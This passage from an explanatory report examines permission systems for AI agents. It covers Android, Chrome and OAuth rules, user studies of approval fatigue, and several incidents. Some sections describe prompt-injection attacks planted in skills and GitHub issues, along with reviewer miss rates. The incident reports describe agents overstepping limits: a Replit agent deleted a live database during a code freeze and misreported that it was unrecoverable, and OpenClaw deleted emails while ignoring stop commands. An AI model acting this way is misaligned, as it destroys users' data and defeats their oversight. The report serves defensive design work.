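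Most real runs contain no attack, so over a year the losses on harmless tasks would matter more than they do in the benchmark. But the benchmark's attackers follow fixed scripts, and a persistent attacker who adjusted the wording to the model would probably succeed more often against an undefended agent. Tiffany and colleagues' assumption of a fully controlled agent is a better guide to that danger, though it doesn't show how often it arises.

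The case for a manifest is strong for short, clearly specified tasks. On AgentDojo, even the plain list lost at most two tasks out of 97 and ruled out more than four-fifths of the attackers' goals. A model wrote the list in about 20 seconds. A user who asks an agent to pay one bill has little reason to let it send email. Conditions on the arguments add more protection where the user's request contains the right values or says where to find them.

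Open-ended tasks need some way to enlarge the list during the run. Progent asks the user to approve an expansion. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this because it makes the user responsible for enforcement. Their system, Sapien, sends the refusal back to the agent, which has to find a way to finish within the policy. If the policy omits the only action that would complete the task, the agent can't finish, and the user has to start again with a clearer request.

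## Platform rules: how a program asks for more after approval

Programs were asking users for more access, as Progent does, long before AI agents existed. Phones, browsers and online services had rules for these requests, and the newer rules for agents borrow from them. The rules differ mostly in which changes call for asking the user again.

### Android: one list, then questions during use

Up to version 5.1, Android requested all of an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. If an update wanted another "dangerous" permission (Android's term for one that reaches private data or can seriously affect other apps), the phone kept the old version until the user accepted. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) reports that most developers responded by requesting more permissions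 than they needed in their first releases.

Since version 6, listing a dangerous permission in the manifest only allows the app to ask for it. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* sets out what happens next:

1. The user starts something that needs the permission. In an example from Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, the user presses a button to send an audio message, and the app then requests the microphone.
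2. Android shows its own dialog, which the app can't change. For the microphone, camera and location, newer versions offer "Only this time", and that access ends soon after the user leaves the app.
3. If the user refuses, the app should keep working without the feature.
4. If the user refuses the same permission again, Android stops showing the dialog for it, so the app can't keep asking until the user gives in.

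Android classifies some permissions as "normal", meaning low-risk, and grants them at installation without prompting the user. Internet access is one of them, so an app that gets permission to read the user's contacts can already send those contacts anywhere.

#### How groups let an app gain access silently

To keep the number of dialogs down, Android doesn't ask again when an app adds a permission from a group in which the user has already granted one.

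Calciati and colleagues demonstrated this with BirthDayDroid, an open-source app that reads the contact list to remind people of birthdays. They made a new version that also requested `GET_ACCOUNTS`, collected the names of the user's accounts with services such as Facebook and Google, and sent them to the researchers' server. The new permission was in the contacts group, so Android granted it without a dialog. Akanji and colleagues found that Android 16 still does this in all nine groups they tested.

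The added permission can be much more powerful than the first. An app that reads text messages to pick up login codes can add permission to send messages, including to premium-rate numbers. Akanji and colleagues counted 1,057 cases in which an app that could read messages added permission to send them.

In their data, 17% of apps gained permissions this way, which is close to the share that Calciati and colleagues found in one app store, counting only releases after Android 6. Both teams compared manifests, so they had to assume that the user had granted the earlier permission. Calciati and colleagues also searched the apps' code and found that it used over 56% of the automatically granted permissions.

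Most of the apps that gained permissions silently aren't malicious. In the data from Akanji and colleagues, at least 20 antivirus programs flagged 1.6% of them, compared with 1.3% of all apps with several versions. Most of that difference disappeared in comparisons of apps with similar numbers of permissions, but among the apps with the most permissions, the flagged ones were still about twice as likely to expand their permissions.

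Smaller permission groups should reduce silent additions. Android 9 moved the call log out of the phone group in 2018, and silent additions to the text-message and call-log groups were 80% lower in 2020 than in 2017. But Google's app store also restricted those permissions around the same time, so it's hard to tell how much the split contributed.

Telling users about added permissions would burden them less than asking for approval. Akanji and colleagues built an app that notifies users of these additions and ran it for 96 days on one phone with 214 apps. It reported 23 silent additions, or about one every four days. Users who object still have limited options, because Android's settings often control a whole group of permissions together. For example, a user who granted access to photos and later finds that the app has added videos can't switch off videos without also switching off photos.

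### Chrome: a new warning disables the extension

Chrome asks the user to accept an extension's required permissions at installation, and it installs updates automatically. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, the browser then compares the new version's permission warnings with those for the permissions the user has already granted. If there is a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts it.

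Comparing warnings lets Chrome skip some unnecessary prompts. An extension that can read the browsing history can already work out which sites the user visits most, so Chrome doesn't ask again when the extension adds the permission for that list. This is safer than Android's grouping because the extension gains nothing new. Android groups reading text messages with sending them, although an app that can read them can't necessarily send them.

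Chrome still lets an update add some permissions without asking the user, because it considers them relatively harmless and gives them no warning. It also remembers every permission the user has granted and not revoked. If version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 brings it back, Chrome doesn't ask users who installed version 1 to approve it again.

Disabling the extension can lose its developer many users. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update meant to let one website open two pop-up windows. The only suitable permission also covered camera, microphone and location settings, and the warning mentioned them. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. Maddock thinks most of them had stopped using it long before and only noticed it because of the prompt.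 If so, the rule had the useful side effect of removing an extension with broad access from the browsers of people who no longer wanted it.

Maddock then made the permission optional. The developer lists optional permissions in the manifest, but the extension gets them only if it requests them later, in response to a user action such as clicking a button. Chrome for Developers recommends this partly because adding an optional permission never disables the extension. The manifest then works as an upper limit, much like the hidden manifest that Roesner and colleagues proposed for phones. This limit can be very loose, though, because a developer who can't know in advance which sites the extension will need can list every secure website as optional.

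### OAuth and tool servers

OAuth is the standard that most online services use to let an application act on a user's account. The application requests permissions, called scopes, the service's authorisation server asks the user to approve them, and the application receives a token. The server may grant fewer scopes than the application requested, but must then report which ones it granted. An application can start with a few scopes and send a second request when the user tries a feature that needs more.

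The 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies this to tool servers that agents reach over the web. Support is optional. A server that communicates directly with the agent's software on the same machine is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead, so this procedure for requesting more access doesn't apply to it.

#### One request, from refusal to new token

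Suppose an agent has summarised a repository's issues using a token with one scope, here called `issues:read`. The user now asks the agent to reply to one of the issues.

1. The client, which is the software that runs the agent, calls the server's reply tool with the token it has.
2. The server refuses and names the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
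                         scope="issues:write"
```

3. The client adds this scope to the ones it requested before, which gives `issues:read issues:write`.
4. The client opens the authorisation server's page in a browser, where the user can approve the longer list.
5. The authorisation server returns a short code, and the client exchanges the code for a new token.
6. The client repeats the call. If the server keeps refusing, the client should give up after a few attempts.

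The third step addresses a mistake that clients used to make. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally, who works for the software company WunderGraph, describes testing the protocol's own example client against a server with a separate scope for each kind of tool. When the client needed permission to write, it requested only that and received a token that no longer allowed reading. The next read failed, so the client requested only read permission and lost write permission, and the browser kept opening new approval pages. Soormally proposed that clients keep a running list of their scopes, and the July specification recommends this.

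If *S* is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and *C* the set named in the refusal, the next request is:

*S′ = S ∪ C*

This fixes the loop, but the token can only gain scopes, because the flow has no step for giving one back. An agent that summarises issues, then fixes a build, then updates a second project ends up with the scopes for all three tasks. The token is then too broad in the same way as a single manifest for many tasks, although it gains the scopes one approval at a time. The specification recommends accumulating scopes but doesn't require it, so a cautious client could start each task with a fresh, narrow token, though it would need more approvals.

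The specification doesn't guarantee that a person decides, either. It lets the authorisation server involve the user only "if necessary", so a server could issue the larger token by itself. An agent that runs overnight under its own account has no user to send to a browser. Its client may try to get the extra scopes anyway or abandon the call.

The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes the first call needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if the publisher lists every scope, the client will request them all at the first login.

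Some clients have made it difficult for a program to request more access after approval. The bug report *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026) describes a version of the coding tool Cursor that offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session, so the user had to log out and start again. If many clients worked like this, publishers would have the same reason as early Android developers to request everything at the start.

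### Coding agents: rules for each action

Coding agents mostly decide whether to ask for approval based on the action they are about to take. In Claude Code, the user or organisation writes rules to allow, ask about or deny particular tool calls. If several rules match a call, deny rules take priority, then ask rules, then allow rules. OpenAI's Codex has two settings. One determines which files and network connections the sandbox lets the agent's commands reach, and the other determines when the agent stops for approval, for example before a command that has to run outside the sandbox.

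These questions come when the user can see what the agent wants to do, which is an advantage over approving a list at installation. But an answer can still allow more than the user intended. For example, a rule that allows `npm test`, the command that runs a project's tests, matches only the text of the command, so if the agent changes the tests, it can run them without asking again.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines rules like these with a manifest for each skill. The manifest lists what the skill may do and can attach conditions, such as staying inside the project's folder. During the run, SkillGuard compares each action with the manifest, the workspace's default rules and the user's earlier answers, and blocks any action that none of these authorise. When a permission is sensitive enough to need consent, the user can approve the action once, approve it for the rest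 of the session under the same conditions, or refuse.

Permission to run shell commands could allow almost any action, so SkillGuard uses a second, small agent to examine each command and any scripts it refers to. This agent lists the files, network connections and other resources the command needs, and SkillGuard checks those too. This is a sensible way to handle a general-purpose tool, but it depends on a model interpreting the script correctly.

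In tests with instructions planted in skills, SkillGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 36.7% to 18.0% when the instructions were obvious and from 35.3% to 20.7% when they blended in with the skill's purpose. About a fifth of attacks still worked, many more than in the best results for task manifests on AgentDojo, but the benchmarks are too different to compare directly. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions are too coarse and need lists of approved values. SkillGuard used about 25% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on average. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though Codex completed slightly fewer.

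### Which changes lead to a new question

The three older systems respond to different events:

| What changes | Android | Chrome extensions | MCP servers using OAuth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program requests more | A dialog at first use, unless the user has already granted that group | Chrome disables the extension if there is a new warning | A request for a new token if a call needs a missing scope |
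| Code or descriptions change but permissions don't | No question | No question | No question |
| The program uses a new resource | Usually no question, since access to contacts covers all of them | A question, unless approved access already covers the site | No question if the scope covers it |
| The user starts a new task | No question | No question | No question if the scopes cover it |
| Time passes | Android resets permissions if the app goes unused for months | Temporary access to a tab ends when the user leaves the page | The token may expire, but the client can often renew it without asking |

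For agents, the lack of a prompt asking the user about a new task matters most when the token is old. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server, and the token is still valid, so the call succeeds. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm the call first, because the procedure for requesting more access starts only when a scope is missing.

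Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet company Cloudflare, proposes approving access by task. A person defines a template for each kind of task, and each run gets its own credential, which expires when the run ends. An agent may still ask for a scope through MCP's procedure, but it can't get one that goes beyond the template. Broader access requires a newly authorised task.

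This is stricter than the leases of Parkinson and colleagues, which can add access during a run. It would prevent the slow build-up of scopes, and an attacker couldn't use a planted instruction to persuade the user to widen a task already under way. But whenever open-ended work goes beyond the template, somebody has to authorise a second task and pass on the results of the first.

### Taking back what nobody uses

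Android is unusual in removing access after a long period without use. According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, if the user doesn't interact with an app for "a few months", Android resets its dangerous permissions, and the app has to ask again. A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company keeps the period vague to stop developers from gaming an exact figure.

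The clock measures use of the whole app rather than each permission. A hiking app that someone opens every week could keep access to their contacts two years after last needing it. Android may also treat the app as active when another app uses part of it, even if the user never opens it. Such a clock would easily miss unused permissions in an agent's connections, because an agent that reads issues every morning keeps the connection active while its permission to delete repositories goes unused.

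Silverlock proposes reviewing individual permissions against a log of what each run used. If a permission goes unused through many successful runs, the system suggests removing it from the template. It can also suggest adding a permission that runs repeatedly lacked. A person approves either change, and it applies only to future runs. Human approval is justified because an attacker could make an agent request something repeatedly until it looked routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

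### A tool that changes under the same manifest

None of the platform rules in the table applies when a program starts using its existing permissions differently. Suppose a user approves a tool server that reads GitHub issues and may contact the network. Its publisher later releases a version that also sends each issue's text to an advertising company. The name, permissions and scopes stay the same, so comparing the lists shows no difference. Calciati and colleagues cite studies in which phone apps leaked more information over time even though their permission lists hadn't changed.

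The publisher of a tool server can change what an agent does by changing a tool's description, without changing the code. A sandbox like the one Bühler and colleagues built limits what a changed tool can reach, but it doesn't notify the user that the tool has changed.

Version pinning is the simplest way to notice. Instead of running the latest release, the owner records one version, say 1.4.2, and the agent keeps using it until somebody approves another. But a version number is only a label, and a careless or hostile registry could deliver different files under it. A cryptographic hash closes that gap. This is a short string computed from the files themselves, and in practice any change to them produces a different string. The software that runs the agent can then do the following:

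1. When the user approves a tool, it computes a hash of the code, the tool descriptions and the manifest, and stores the result.
2. Before each run, it computes the hash again.
3. If the two differ, it doesn't start the tool until someone has approved the new version.

A publisher can also sign the hash, but the stored hash is still needed to force a new decision, because a publisher who turns hostile, or an attacker who steals the signing key, can sign the harmful version too.

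Hashes work well for agent skills, whose files are on the user's machine, although a script can still download code that the hash doesn't cover unless the sandbox blocks it. They work less well for a server that runs on its publisher's machines. The agent's software can hash the tool descriptions it receives but has no access to the code, so the publisher can change what a tool does without changing its description.

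Pinning also delays security fixes along with harmful changes. When an update is available, deciding whether to accept it is harder than deciding whether to grant a new permission. Most people can understand a request to send email, but they can't judge an update from a notice that 14 files have changed, so someone qualified has to read the changes. Maddock reports that human reviewers do this for updates to the add-ons that Firefox recommends, and an organisation could do the same for the tools its agents use. For a single user with dozens of skills, the most that is practical is probably to pin each version, run it in a tight sandbox, and update only when there is a reason to.

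## User studies and usage records: how people decide on permission requests

Most platform rules end with a prompt asking the user for permission, so the protection they give depends on how people answer. Researchers have studied how phone users respond to these prompts since about 2012. The evidence on agents is much newer, and some of the most striking figures come from a company that sells agents.

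### Permission lists at installation

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether users read the list of permissions that Android then showed before an app was installed. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. The online respondents also chose what each of three permission warnings would let an app do, and only 3% got all three right.

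The 3% comes from a strict test. Some answers depended on fine distinctions, such as whether permission to read the calendar also allows editing it. For the camera permission, the correct answer was to tick all four options, because any app could open the photo library without permission, a fact the researchers discovered only later. In the laboratory, a fifth of the participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. That might work for the manifest of a popular tool server, but it is less likely to work for a task manifest, which usually has only one reader.

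### Requests during use

People who accept an app's permission list may still object to how the app later uses those permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones logged each use of a permission and occasionally took a screenshot. Afterwards, participants looked at the screenshots and said whether they had expected the access and whether they would have blocked it. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked over a third of the requests.

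One screenshot shows a user playing solitaire while Spotify looks for nearby Wi-Fi networks in the background. Participants' answers depended mainly on how sensitive they considered the data and whether they understood why the app needed it. But people answering a survey can choose to block a request without losing any app features. In an earlier experiment that Wijesekera and colleagues cite, withholding data or supplying fake data broke a third of the apps tested.

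Android has since moved its permission requests to the moment of use. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries made on their own phones over 30 days. People were more than twice as likely to refuse unexpected requests as expected ones. They refused 15.4% of requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one.

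Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better decisions. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps in which many of the explanations were wrong, and a false explanation may reassure people as much as a true one. But users who approve nearly every request aren't necessarily careless. About 29% of the participants who said they were sensitive about privacy refused few requests, and this group tended to be better at predicting which permissions an app would request.

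### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is the best-known figure for agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not reflect a change in users' behaviour.

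Anthropic treats the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because it also depends on what the agent asks for. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful user who refuses only those ten approves 99% of the requests. A user who refuses 70 at random approves 93% and, on average, stops fewer than one of the harmful ten, so the worse reviewer has the lower approval rate. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

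Anthropic's August post reports an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode missed.

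The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of reflexive approval, at least in that setting. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The experiment also supported a product decision that Anthropic was announcing in the same post. People probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own machines, though nobody has measured how much more.

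Many users write rules to avoid permission prompts, and these rules tend to be broad. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had their own rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node.js program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An owner who writes a manifest to stop interruptions has much the same reason as an app developer to request more permissions than needed.

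### What developers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful checking would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

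Respondents said they concentrate on requests that seem risky. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. This is sensible, but it depends on recognising the risk. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, but a deceived agent can leak a private file if it can read the file and has some way to send it out. Most respondents also said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but a request to read a folder may not show that the folder contains any.

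These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were unusually lenient.

Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the study's 290 incident reports. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

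### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Standing rules may help, because people can decide once, calmly, before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and evening tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read recent bank transactions and post publicly that the user was travelling.

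Participants used one of three designs:

- In the first group, they approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- In the third, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

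Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% | 129 seconds |

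After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the required actions under every design. With standing rules, each person saw about seven fewer prompts than when approving each action, but writing the rules took up much of the time saved, and the remaining time difference could be due to chance.

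#### Why the rules protected so little

Participants mostly avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The table shows what happened to the 245 overreach actions that the assistant attempted in this group.

| Rule covering the action | Actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
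| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| **Total** | **245** | **148** | **97** |

Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. If they had approved the actions they were asked about at the first group's rate of 40.3%, about 95 would have gone ahead, and standing rules would have protected slightly better than approving each action individually.

The high approval rate may partly reflect who saw the prompts, since people who chose "never" had no further decisions to make in that category and those who remained were probably more lenient. But the overall blocking rate, which counts everyone in the group, was still about 20 points lower. Almost everyone approved the most harmless overreach action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rate was still higher for people with standing rules (61%) than for people who decided on each action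 individually (32%).

Yan can't say why the rules made people more willing to approve. People who had just set rules may have assumed that any request that reached them had already passed a check. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't indicate how well they were protected.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The money category covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass the user hadn't, so either "allow" or "never" would have been wrong for one of them. Narrower rules might have helped. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know what would happen that day, which is the usual difficulty with a list fixed in advance.

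#### How far the result goes

The experiment compares three complete designs that differ in several ways, including who writes the rules, when people decide, and which actions they see, so it can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. It also lasted one simulated day, with no real money or messages at stake. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in, so asking people to approve each action could work much worse over a working week.

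Recruitment is a smaller concern. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. Among the 94 eligible people from the random stage, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of each action, but only 16 of the 94 had used standing rules.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people won't write firm rules, software could try to learn their preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people which personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations, such as booking a flight. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or decide for that occasion only. A language model then predicted their decisions from their earlier answers, some facts about them, and the choices of similar users.

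The software's predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. When the researchers accepted only predictions above a high confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered 25.9% of requests. At that threshold, out of 1,000 requests, the software would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong and leave the other 741 to the user.

Without any record of a user's earlier decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9%. A program that approved every request would have scored slightly higher, because 69% of the decisions in the data were approvals. But it would also have granted every request people wanted to refuse, whereas the model wrongly granted about 31% of them. With a user's answers from one to four tasks, the model's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

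The test was easier than real use would be, because it included only the "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers applied to a single occasion and were left out, though these are presumably the cases where people are least sure of a general rule. Yan's participants showed the same reluctance to set a general rule when they chose "ask".

The main problem is that the model predicts what people would approve, including their mistakes, and making it more accurate would not fix this. Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the assistant needed it, and 38% of the time even when they correctly judged that it didn't. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so software that had learned perfectly from them would have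 done the same.

### What current agents offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control agents' permissions. They checked whether each one required little work from the user, defined its rules precisely, and enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. Every proposal offered at least one of these properties, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. This omission is serious because people approve so many requests in a hurry.

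Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could hardly see or control. In the Claude chatbot, a tool marked "Needs approval" could still create an email draft without asking, because the software treated the user's request as implied permission. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, let users grant a session access to a folder but not revoke it. ChatGPT's agent mode could open Gmail in its remote browser without the approval that the ordinary chat required.

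Products change quickly, and outsiders can't inspect how these agents make decisions, so some details may already be out of date. The findings still matter for manifests because a user who sees "Needs approval" will assume the setting is enforced.

### Fewer questions or automatic review

Permission systems probably need to ask less often, but that isn't enough. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts when they approved each action and about ten under the other two designs, but they didn't examine the prompts more critically when there were fewer. Plain language isn't enough either, since the participants who approved each action still let through 40% of the overreach. The prompts described the assistant's intended actions but didn't indicate which ones went beyond the user's request, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues recommend permission systems make. For the issue summary, a useful prompt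 would state that the user asked for a summary and that the agent is requesting permission to publish a file.

Separate software, not the agent, should write that explanation from the request and the proposed action, because an attacker may be controlling the agent. Users deserve the same protection as Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's comments, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

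Automatic review doesn't tire, and the results with planted commands suggest that it catches far more than a distracted person does. But in tests that Anthropic reported in March, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It usually recognised the danger in the actions it missed but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

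An independent company tested resistance to prompt injection for Anthropic. With OpenAI's coding agent, automatic review reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the Claude result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works.

The two methods can also undermine each other. In Yan's experiment, the model identified all seven overreach actions and passed them to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Blocking everything the model passed on would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed. Claude Code's auto mode deals with this by refusing the action and letting the agent try another approach. It returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

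For most agents, it makes sense to enforce a manifest as the outer limit, automatically review risky actions within it, and ask the user a few questions about anything beyond it. Users might consider those questions more carefully if the agent asked about a whole plan, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. But users may reject plans because they object to the agent's approach rather than the access it needs, and nobody has tested whether they would notice a dangerous permission in a plan.

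For actions that can't be undone, it may be better to make them unavailable to the agent than to have it ask permission. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees prefers to delete files personally when an agent's request to delete them is justified. An owner who does the same can leave deletion out of the manifest.

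## Incident reports: which harms a manifest would have stopped

Experiments can measure how people and models handle permissions, but with little at stake. Three of the four incidents described here involved real data, and the fourth was a staged attack on a widely used tool server. For each one, we ask which permission allowed the harm, whether the task needed it, and whether an enforced manifest would have stopped it. The answer to the last question often depends on whether the manifest covers one task or all of a user's work.

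### GitHub's tool server, May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's tool server, and planted an instruction in one of the game's public issues. When they asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and put what it found in a public pull request on the game. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

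The leak required permission to read private repositories and write to a public one, neither of which the user's request needed. The agent had both permissions because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works on the user's account. The server's code had no bug, so GitHub couldn't have fixed this with a patch.

An enforced manifest limited to the game's repository would have stopped the leak. The manifest could still have allowed write access, because the agent couldn't have published private data that it couldn't read.

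A manifest for the user's ordinary work might not have helped. A developer who maintains a public game and several private projects often works on both in the same week, and a manifest that covers both would again allow the dangerous combination.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one repository. Software outside the model compares each call with the earlier ones and refuses it if the repository has changed. This suits ordinary work better than a fixed list because the user can start a session on any repository without declaring it first, but it would still hinder tasks that span two repositories. Invariant Labs sells the software that applies this rule, so it has a reason to call ordinary token permissions too rigid. However, Parkinson and colleagues, who are academics, describe much the same difficulty.

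Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could also have prevented the leak. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials. The scan checks data rather than permissions, and it should prevent some serious leaks. But it would probably have let through the personal details in the demonstration, such as the salary, because they aren't credentials.

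### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, during which nobody was supposed to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent also told Lemkin that the data was gone for good, but he recovered it.

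No attacker was involved. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent itself gave this explanation when Lemkin questioned it. Since the agent was wrong about the recovery, its account of its motives is weak evidence. It is much better established that the agent could write directly to the live database.

The agent had to write to a database to develop the app, and Replit gave each app only one, which held both test and live data. A manifest entry that allowed the agent to change test records would also have allowed it to change live ones. Withholding permission to delete would have protected the live data, but developers routinely delete test records and tables. A manifest couldn't have limited the agent to test data until Replit put test and live data in different databases.

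During the freeze, however, the only remaining work was to discuss the app, so the agent didn't need to write anything. A read-only manifest would have prevented the deletion without hindering Lemkin's work. SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze, so the eleven warnings were the data's only protection from the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and announced separate databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy.

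The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval, and the user can test the app on a copy. This is more informative than a prompt showing a command, but the last safeguard is again a person clicking "approve". The rule also covers only the live database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database, an agent that could write to it with stored login details would have the same kind of access that caused the 2025 deletion.

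### A safety researcher's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request, which Willison (2026) reproduces, included the words "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started moving many old emails to the trash. Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it continued. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

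Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw ran out of room in the model's context and lost the instruction when it compressed the earlier text. Yue had also tried to delete every line in the agent's settings that told it to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

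The exact cause matters less than the fact that the restriction existed only as text for the model to read. Yan makes this point about the case and adds that a person who intervenes after the agent has started may be too late.

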